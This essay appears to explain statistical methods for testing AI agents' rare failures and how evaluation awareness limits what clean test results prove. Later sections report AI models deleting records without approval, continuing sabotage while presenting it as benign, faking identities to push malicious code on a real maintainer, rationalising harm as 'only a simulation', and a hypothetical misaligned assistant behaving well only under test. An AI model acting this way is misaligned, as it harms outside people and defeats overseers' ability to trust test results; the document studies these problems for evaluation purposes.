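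Another problem is that the score counts every repeat of a failure. Judging by the same cost figures, about 87% of trials failed under Thompson sampling with features, so the method often returned to tasks already known to fail. A developer learns much less from the fourth failure on one task than from the first failure on another. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. The office company could set a task aside after two or three failures, send it to the developer and use the remaining tests on other tasks.

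They also warn against treating a task as safe because it got few trials, since the procedure may have dropped it after one or two lucky runs.

### Why these failures are not a failure rate

The 43% and 87% come from the same agent on the same tasks, so the share of failures in a search depends on where the testers looked. The company can correct for this by weighting each region's failure rate by its exposure, provided it fixes the number of tests in each region beforehand and picks typical tasks within it. (Importance sampling applies a similar correction to individual cases.) After an adaptive search, the failure rates within regions or tasks can also be biased.

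Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when testers favour options with high averages so far, the recorded averages tend to be too low. If a task happens to fail more than usual in its first few runs, testers will run it again, and its observed failure rate will fall back towards the true one. If it happens to fail less than usual, they will move on, and the low figure will remain. In the simplest case, testers run two tasks once each and then give a third run to whichever failed, or to the first task if there is a tie. If both tasks really fail half the time, the average recorded failure rate for each is about 44%. In a safety test, this error makes the agent look safer than it is.

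Other habits make the agent look worse than it is. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that stopping when the results look high, or reporting only the option with the highest average, biases that average upward. If 1% of deletions fail and testers stop at the first failure, the failure rate they record will average 4.7%. A search that combines both kinds of habit could overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

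The simplest remedy is a separate sample. Nie and colleagues point out that researchers who can collect their own data can avoid the bias by choosing the sample without looking at earlier results. The office company can search adaptively first, let the developer repair the faults it finds, and then run the Neyman plan on the repaired version with new tasks and a fixed number of tests for each kind of task. The failures from the search still prove that particular faults exist.

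### Detecting that an update made the agent worse

Comparing two versions usually takes more tests than checking one version against a limit, because both failure rates are uncertain. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, presents a system for testing whether an update has made an agent worse. He says that it takes about 100 runs of each task to detect a ten-point fall in the success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. However, his formula for comparing two versions gives a higher number. For success rates *p* before the update and *q* after it, each version needs about:

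8.6 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² runs

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 214 runs of each version. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found the same pattern for whole benchmarks. Detecting a two-point improvement took about nine complete runs for each agent, and a one-point improvement took 36.

AgentAssay can reduce the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it is strong enough to pass or fail the agent. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this took 22 runs on average, compared with a fixed 100. But every run passed, so that average applies only to clearing an agent that never fails. His theory predicts an average of about 52 runs when the true success rate is exactly 90%, and about 34 when it is exactly 80%.

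Bhardwaj also reports that "behavioural fingerprints", which compare features such as the length and structure of the agent's work, had an 86% chance of detecting a change, while pass-or-fail testing had no chance because no version's success rate had fallen. A change in behaviour may be harmless, so detecting one could give the company a reason to test an update further, but would not show that the update made the agent more dangerous. He is still preparing experiments with deliberately worsened agents.

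Detecting changes in rare failures takes many more tests. By the same formula, detecting that unauthorised deletions had doubled from 1% to 2% would take about 2,500 deletions by each version. Bhardwaj notes that testers can halve the new work by reusing stored results from the old version, provided that the tasks and conditions match. This could help the office company with later updates. For the current repair, the company should test the agent against its limit of 1 in 1,000, because an agent no worse than the suspended version may still be deleting records without approval.

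## Measuring failures too rare for ordinary testing

Ordinary testing can check whether the agent meets the office company's limit of 1 unauthorised deletion in 1,000 requests, but the agent's developer may need a much lower limit. Suppose its customers together make a million deletion requests a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent would delete records without approval about 1,000 times a day, and even at 1 in a million it would do so about once a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) points out that at this scale, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent.

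An estimate's precision depends on how many failures testers see. With *k* failures, the standard error is about 1/√*k* of the true rate, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the failure rate is one in a million, testers would need about 100 million ordinary runs to see that many. At ten seconds per run, this would take one machine about 32 years. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 100 billion runs.

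### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that case *x* comes up in real work, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the agent fails in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate μ is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all cases. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that testers pick case *x*, multiplying and dividing by it changes nothing:

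μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The last expression is an average over cases drawn from *q*. Testers can therefore draw *n* cases from *q* and calculate:

estimate of μ = (1/*n*) × sum over the tests of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the weight of the case. If testers run a case 1,000 times as often as it occurs, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every case in which the agent can fail.

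The ideal sampling distribution is *q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*)/μ. Every test drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly μ, so one test would give the right answer. Nobody can use this distribution, because it requires knowing μ, but a practical one should approximate it by making failures common and keeping different kinds of failure in the same proportions as in real work.

For example, suppose the repaired agent still deletes without approval in 2% of requests where the approval message arrives during compaction, and that this timing occurs in 1 request in 10,000. The failure rate is then 2 in a million, and measuring it to within 10% would take 50 million ordinary runs. Instead, the testers run 5,000 requests and make the message arrive during compaction every time. They should see about 100 failures, each weighted by 1/10,000. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/5,000, or 2 in a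 million, with a standard error of about 10%.

### A confident estimate that misses most failures

Now suppose the agent also deletes without approval in 1% of the requests it retries after a network time-out, and that 1 request in 1,000 is retried this way. This adds 10 failures per million requests, so the true rate is 12 per million. Because the testers never ran such a request, they would still report 2 per million, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4, and could not detect the error from their data.

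Giving time-outs a tiny share of the tests satisfies the mathematical condition but doesn't solve the problem. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of being a time-out, a failure in a time-out test has a weight of 1,000. About 19,999 times out of 20,000, the testers would see no such failure and report a failure rate of roughly 2 in a million. The remaining time, they would see one and report a rate of 20%. These estimates average out to the right answer, but testers who run the set of tests only once will almost always report a rate that is too low.

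Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. In simplified notation, the squared relative error is:

(1/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *r* is the share of tests that fail, and *D* measures how far the mix of failures in the tests differs from the mix in real work. If compaction is the only route to failure, *r* is 0.02 and *D* is zero, which gives the 10% above. With time-outs at one in a million, *D* is about 1.4 million, and the true standard error is nearly 120 times the failure rate. The testers would still calculate about 10%, because they haven't seen the failures that make *D* large. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can look normal even when the tests have missed such failures.

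Sampling methods that concentrate on one rare event can underestimate a broader one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) used two such methods to target a small language model's most toxic stories, then reused the same samples with a wider definition of toxic. The true rate rose from 44 to 289 per million, but the two methods estimated 113 and 121, missing about 60% of it.

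The usual protection is to draw some of the tests from the original distribution. If a share α of the *n* tests comes from ordinary work, no weight can exceed 1/α, and in the worst case the estimate is about as precise as one from α*n* ordinary tests. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this "defensive mixture" for vehicles and drones. Testers first fit a statistical model to predict the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then draw some tests from the likely failure region and the rest from normal operation, weight the results, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic.

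Mixing prevents absurd weights, but it may not find the missing failures. If the developer adds 5,000 ordinary requests to its 5,000 compaction tests, there is only a 5% chance that the added requests will include a time-out failure. The developer should therefore report two results, about 2 failures per million from the compaction fault and an upper bound of 600 per million (3/5,000) on everything else. The developer could use some tests to check other conditions that might cause trouble, instead of running millions of ordinary requests to lower the second figure. For example, a thousand requests with time-outs would have produced about ten failures.

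### Learning where the failures are

When testers don't know which cases to favour, they can use the cross-entropy method to learn a sampling distribution from the failures they find:

1. Draw test cases from the original distribution.
2. Keep the cases that failed, and weight each by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).
3. For each feature of the task, shift the sampling distribution towards the values that are common among the weighted failures.
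4. Draw new cases from the shifted distribution and repeat.
5. After a set number of rounds, mix the original distribution back in and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this method on three small language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999% reliability. They tested the models on school maths problems, varying the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures were heavily clustered. In one problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

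In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. Most gains were above 2, but some were close to 1. The 156-fold gain came from taking a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With a vote over four answers, the gain on the same problem and model was 1.06. When an office agent deletes a record, it acts without a majority vote, so the gain for such agents may be nearer the low end.

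The method also needs some failures to work from, because a round that produces none leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. The failure rates they compared on one problem were 0.025% to 0.061%, well above the 0.001% that five nines allows. Where they saw no failures, they could give only an upper bound of about 0.0005%.

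### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most probable wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation in its wording, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

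To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, the researchers sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This is the same estimator as before, applied to whole answers. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching results, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

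The comparison can't confirm much lower probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million answer. Angell and colleagues left out of it any requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is poor evidence about another. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase.

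Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. They also sampled from an altered copy of the model, but trained the copy without needing examples of the event. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. These estimates are crude, but they can distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million.

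The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the best gain was 11. For fairly common events, the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling, by a factor of about 60 for an event with a probability of 1 in 400.

### Following promising partial outputs

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged and concentrates testing on unfinished outputs that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose testers start 100 outputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause them partway through. Ninety-eight look ordinary and two look suspect. The testers randomly cut the ordinary group to 50 and copy the suspect outputs until there are 50 of those too. Each group keeps its total weight, so each ordinary output now has a weight of 0.98/50, and each suspect one has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The model then continues all 100. If five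 suspect outputs end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Testers can also regroup several times before the outputs are finished.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however testers form the groups, but bad grouping makes it less precise. One story opening had about a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of leading to a toxic ending. Grouping by the model's internal state early on and by a toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout made it less than half as efficient, probably because early fragments of a toxic story don't look toxic.

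With the better grouping, the average of 40 estimates was within about 1% to 4% of the reference value. But the reference came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so its standard error was about 28%. Individual estimates also varied by more than the probability itself, so a developer who ran the method once with this budget would learn little more than the rough scale of the problem.

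The method samples from the unmodified model, which is an advantage if the developer later widens its definition of failure. In the toxicity test described earlier, the better-grouped versions stayed within about 2% of the reference after the widest change.

Subset simulation also approaches a rare event in stages. It multiplies together the probability of reaching each stage from the previous one, so five stages with a 10% chance each give 1 in 100,000. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 100,000 samples could then replace ten million. They applied a version to a simulated population of users, a small share of whom try to get around a model's safety rules over five turns of conversation. This setup is closer to real use than a fixed prompt. The estimates had an average error of 2.6%, but the reference values used to measure that error were themselves uncertain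 by about 28%. The method also needs labelled examples of failures to correct its estimates.

Some methods for estimating an event's probability return zero when the event is rare enough. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found this when searching for inputs that make small models produce a chosen word. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. They conclude that the better choice depends on how harmful each error would be, and that an overestimate may be preferable where a missed failure would be catastrophic.

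### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer that can't test as many requests as customers will send can try to extrapolate from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test request's probability of failure and examine how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. They assume that −ln(−ln *p*) rises linearly with ln *n*, where *p* is the highest probability of failure among *n* requests, and fit the line to the ten riskiest requests.

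For example, suppose the riskiest 1 request in 100 has a failure probability *p* of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold step in rarity, it reaches 3.9 for the riskiest 1 request in 100,000, which gives a forecast failure probability of about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the results were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, so they don't account for new kinds of customers. Because each forecast relies on ten requests, it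 is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

### What an agent's safety claim still needs

The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from text:

| Study | Systems tested | Failures measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Three small language models | Wrong answers to maths problems |
| Angell and colleagues | Small and mid-sized language models | Harmful, flattering or invented answers |
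| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma-2 | Chosen words or profanity in short texts |
| Liu and colleagues | A story model and two chat models | Toxic stories and harmful answers |
| Wang and colleagues | An image classifier and a language-model safety filter | Misread digits and evaded safety rules |
| Parulekar and Liu | Very small language models | A chosen next word |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude models | Dangerous information and power-seeking |
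| DNV | A simulated car and drone | Unsafe braking and flight |

Yang and colleagues mention an agent deleting a production database as a reason for their work, but their longest texts had 50 tokens (words or parts of words). None of the language-model studies measured how often an agent with tools fails over a long session.

A claim about an agent's safety covers the mix of tasks it actually receives, so the developer has to know how often each dangerous condition occurs. The weight of 1/10,000 in the compaction example came from that frequency. A single company's log of 20,000 deletion requests would be expected to contain only two with the dangerous timing. That would leave the frequency uncertain by a factor of about 30, making the 10% error from the tests negligible by comparison. The developer could get a better estimate from a day's logs across all its customers, provided the logs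 record when approvals arrive.

Long sessions are a further problem for methods that sample from an altered model, because each session's weight is the product of the weights for its steps. If the altered agent is 10% more likely to take each of 100 actions, the session's weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000. Small differences between sessions can then make the estimate very unstable. The calculation also requires the probabilities the model gave to its outputs, and a company that rents its model may not be able to see these.

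Weighted ensemble sampling avoids these weights and may suit the office agent better. Testers could pause sessions after compaction, make more copies of those that had lost the approval rule, and let them continue. They would have to copy the database along with each session. The cross-entropy method could also work without access to the model, by learning which task features lead to failures.

All these methods require testers to define the failure first and to recognise it reliably. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and acknowledge that these judges make mistakes. With importance sampling, a single mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the developer's mixed set of 10,000 tests, a failure in an ordinary request has a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a failure during compaction. One false alarm among the ordinary requests would therefore count as much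 as 10,000 real failures during compaction, raising the estimate from 2 to about 200 in a million. Someone should check every high-weight failure by hand against the deletion log.

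## What a clean result proves when the agent may recognise the test

Every calculation so far relies on the office agent behaving in a test as it would at work. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Passing the test therefore proved nothing about the cars' emissions on the road.

Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to, an ability called evaluation awareness. It weakens a test result only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model may notice a test but behave as it otherwise would, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation invariance. Its results then remain good evidence.

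### A ceiling on confidence

The office company plans to run its long test sessions in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from real systems and people. Suppose that if the repair failed, there is a 40% chance that the fault will never appear there. The agent might recognise the sandbox and behave better in it, or the sandbox might lack whatever sets the fault off, such as a large enough database. If the fault can appear, it does so in 10% of runs, as before. The probability that an unrepaired agent completes *n* runs without a failure is then:

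0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

More runs shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the repair can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the company starts out 90% confident in the repair, clean sessions can't raise its confidence above 95.7%, however many it runs.

That is barely above the 95.2% the company needs before it restores permission to delete. Even an endless clean record would be worth only 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 10, compared with 90 for an infallible test. The first 23 runs would be worth nothing, and at 1 unit per run, no plan would be worth its cost. The ceiling depends on the chance that the sandbox hides the fault:

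| Chance that the sandbox hides the fault | Highest possible confidence | Most the tests can be worth | Best number of runs | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 29 | 52 |
| 10% | 98.9% | 70 | 28 | 33 |
| 20% | 97.8% | 50 | 27 | 14 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 45% or more, clean sandbox runs are worthless even if they are free.

The ceiling exists because the 40% is the chance that the agent recognises all the runs rather than none. If the agent instead had a separate 40% chance of recognising each run, an unrepaired agent would still fail in 6% of runs, and each clean run would add evidence. The company should then run 41 sessions, for a net value of 33, so an agent that notices only some tests is a much smaller problem than one that notices them all.

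### Treating a test as a game

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testers should allow for an AI that adjusts its behaviour to pass. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never writes insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would prefer to write insecure code when in use.

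The usual argument for testing depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real work. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks everywhere, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so a clean record would cut the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always tell a test from real work, it would behave well in every test, and the chance would stay at 50%.

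Now suppose a misaligned assistant can never tell tests from real work, so it has to sabotage both at the same rate. If it gains nothing from honest work, it does best by sabotaging about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it sabotages about 10 of the 10,000 real tasks. A clean record leaves a 27% chance that an assistant is misaligned. With 10,000 tests, the misaligned assistant's best rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, but its chance of passing would still be 37%, so the extra tests would reduce the harm it does without making it easier to catch.

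The most troubling case is an assistant that can occasionally be certain it is not in a test, perhaps because it sees a real payment clear. If such signs are common enough, a misaligned assistant's best strategy is to behave perfectly until it sees one, which lets it pass any number of tests. In this model, if nothing in the 1,000 tests reveals that they are tests, waiting is the best strategy once more than about 1 in 1,000 real tasks contains a sign. If 5% did, the assistant could sabotage 500 tasks with no risk of failing a test beforehand.

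This argument may not apply to present models, because it assumes that the assistant has stable goals and calculates carefully, and Anthropic found no evidence in its 2026 incidents of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Kovařík and colleagues reply that the problem can arise even if an AI plans nothing. In one experiment, researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates in certain episodes, but the population evolved to replicate quickly in all the others. Training could have a similar effect on a language model if developers penalise bad behaviour only where they look for it.

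Some people would rather wait for stronger evidence of scheming. Kovařík and colleagues answer that scheming might go undetected and that remedies take time to develop. Others expect developers to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues regard both hopes as speculation about future methods, and note that an AI might also learn to mislead examinations of its internal activity. More pessimistic critics worry that testing will fail for very capable systems whatever anyone does, so improving it creates false comfort. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that far from conclusive. They also warn against treating results from such simple models as results about reality.

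The office agent probably isn't strategic, since forgetting a rule or rushing a task would explain what it did. But the ceiling in the table applies whenever a faulty agent has some chance of behaving well throughout testing, whether or not it is strategic.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which describes 297 scenarios in which a model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. UK AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and found no unprompted sabotage. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of sabotage in scenarios like these.

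The results were less clean when the Institute gave models the start of a sabotage attempt generated by another model and let them carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the inherited reasoning discussed sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work as benign in 65% of cases while its private reasoning showed otherwise, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This evidence is less direct because a model may never inherit such a history in real use, but it shows how much a finding of zero sabotage can depend on the starting point.

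When prompted, all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use, so UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests. That ability is far from proof that recognition caused the good behaviour. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never consider the question while working. For this reason, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier round of this research, examined both whether models could make the distinction and whether they tended to. A model may also consider the question and behave no differently.

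Measurements of the last step are scarce. According to cheema, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for test awareness in its automated audits. A judge model connected that awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, which a safety claim needs. In the office company's calculation, 40% is the chance that a fault stays hidden, and that chance could be far lower than the chance that the agent recognises a test.

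### Anthropic's simulated incidents

Recognising a simulated test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated and one that thinks someone is testing its alignment. The first may attack more readily because it expects no real victims, while the second may hold back because it expects scrutiny. A simulated test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

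Anthropic recreated its own incidents as simulated security exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, 82% were severely harmful for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models clearly improved on Mythos 5, but not on some older models, such as Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%).

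These rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the AI model simulating the agent's surroundings was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear authorisation.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do severe harm after reaching it. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

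The innocent explanation is that the newer models correctly recognised the simulation from clues in it. For example, an AI model wrote the human messages, and they may have sounded artificial. In that case the models harmed nobody, and the results are weak evidence of how they would treat a real company. The other explanation is that the models decided they were in a simulation because that belief justified a way to finish an impossible task. If so, they happened to be right, but they would reason the same way on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did.

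### A test that separates the two readings

To test whether models call a setting simulated because of the evidence or because they want an excuse to cause harm, testers could vary two things independently: how obvious the signs of simulation are, and whether the task has a permitted solution. Every run would still be simulated, so nobody would be at risk. Models that follow the evidence should call the setting simulated mainly when the signs are obvious, whether or not the task can be solved within the rules. Models looking for an excuse should call it simulated mainly when the only way forward is harmful, even when the signs point to a real system. The most informative runs combine a task that has no permitted solution with strong signs that the system is real, because models that follow the evidence should do very little harm there.

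Järviniemi and colleagues have run something close to that part of the experiment. They started from a summary of UK AISI's July 2026 incident, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a real software maintainer. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then had various models continue in a simulation. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section saying not to attack, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

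Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued an attack in conditions where, when asked separately, they said it would harm a real person. This counts against the innocent reading, more strongly for Opus 5, which still showed a clear gap between its answers and its actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5.1 showed at most a slight gap on that question. Both models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, and might not have started one themselves.

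The errors in the models' arguments are further evidence. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have one. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution and this attack was the only one left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. All the models gave some invalid reasons, and Mythos 5 gave the most. None of the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real, and honest mistakes would be less likely to favour the convenient conclusion so consistently.

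### Better training or better recognition

To see whether the July behaviour was typical, Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The Claude models that appear in both organisations' tests compare as follows:

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
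|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's broader definition of harm explains some of the difference between the columns. But the two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100, which is a reason not to treat either one as the model's failure rate.

Both columns fall steeply after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the Institute, which published separate analyses of the July incident on 23 October, disagreed about the cause of the fall. Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed, while the Institute could not rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. These positions are compatible, and they differ mainly in which explanation each organisation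 has evidence for.

Anthropic's evidence comes from its September assessment, which compared two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One then practised on a wider range of alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

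This is good evidence that training changed the scores. But the scores came from simulated audits, so the extra exercises might have worked partly by teaching the model what an alignment test looks like.

The Institute found that awareness of being tested rose as harmful behaviour fell. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the fall in harmful behaviour to better alignment.

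Test awareness could easily explain part of the drop in attack rates, but by a rough calculation it could explain all of it only if the newer models almost always recognised the test. If they were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 and held back only when they recognised the test, Opus 5 would have had to recognise it in about 98% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 99.5% to bring the rate down from 60% to the observed figures. If they recognised it in only half of runs, their attack rates in the other half would still be just 2% and 0.6%.

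OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how a clean record can mislead even when the agent doesn't recognise the test. It made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, not concern about harm. When it took over the half-finished attack from July, it often continued it. The 500 runs hadn't revealed this willingness because they made the attack too difficult.

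### Raising the office agent's ceiling

The table of ceilings also shows how much a more realistic test is worth. If a better sandbox would cut the chance that the fault stays hidden from 40% to 20%, testing would go from worthless to a net value of 14. The company should therefore be willing to spend up to 14 units on the improvement, perhaps by using a full-size copy of the database and approval messages that arrive with realistic delays.

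It can also check the sandbox with the suspended version of the agent. If that version completes 30 runs without a failure, the probability that the sandbox hides the fault rises from 40% to 94%, and the company should stop testing there. Anthropic had a similar check in a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a variant trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, so the scenario could at least reveal such behaviour. In both cases, the newer model may be better at recognising tests than the one used for the check.

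Measuring the effect of awareness directly takes more runs. The company could run the suspended agent with and without an obvious sign that it is in a test. If the sign reduced failures from 10% to 4%, the company would need about 310 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably.

Failures in a sandbox can be ambiguous too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a properly repaired agent would delete records in the sandbox without approval because it recognises that they are fake. A failure would then reduce the company's confidence in the repair only from 90% to about 60%, and the maximum value of the tests would fall from 10 to 1.

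Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They note that models sometimes say this in real use too, and that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The company should follow this advice and count the deletion as a failure, because an agent that ignores the approval rule whenever it thinks the records are fake will delete real ones the first time it mistakes real ones for fakes.

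## Weighing the harm a test may do

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skill of seven AI models in 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17, in the nine runs already mentioned, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

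AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, so none of them had to break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the first alert came on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

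A good record for some models would have been a poor guide to the risk from others. The five remaining models completed 44 runs without an incident, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% on the rate of such behaviour, but Mythos 5 behaved this way in 21% of its runs.

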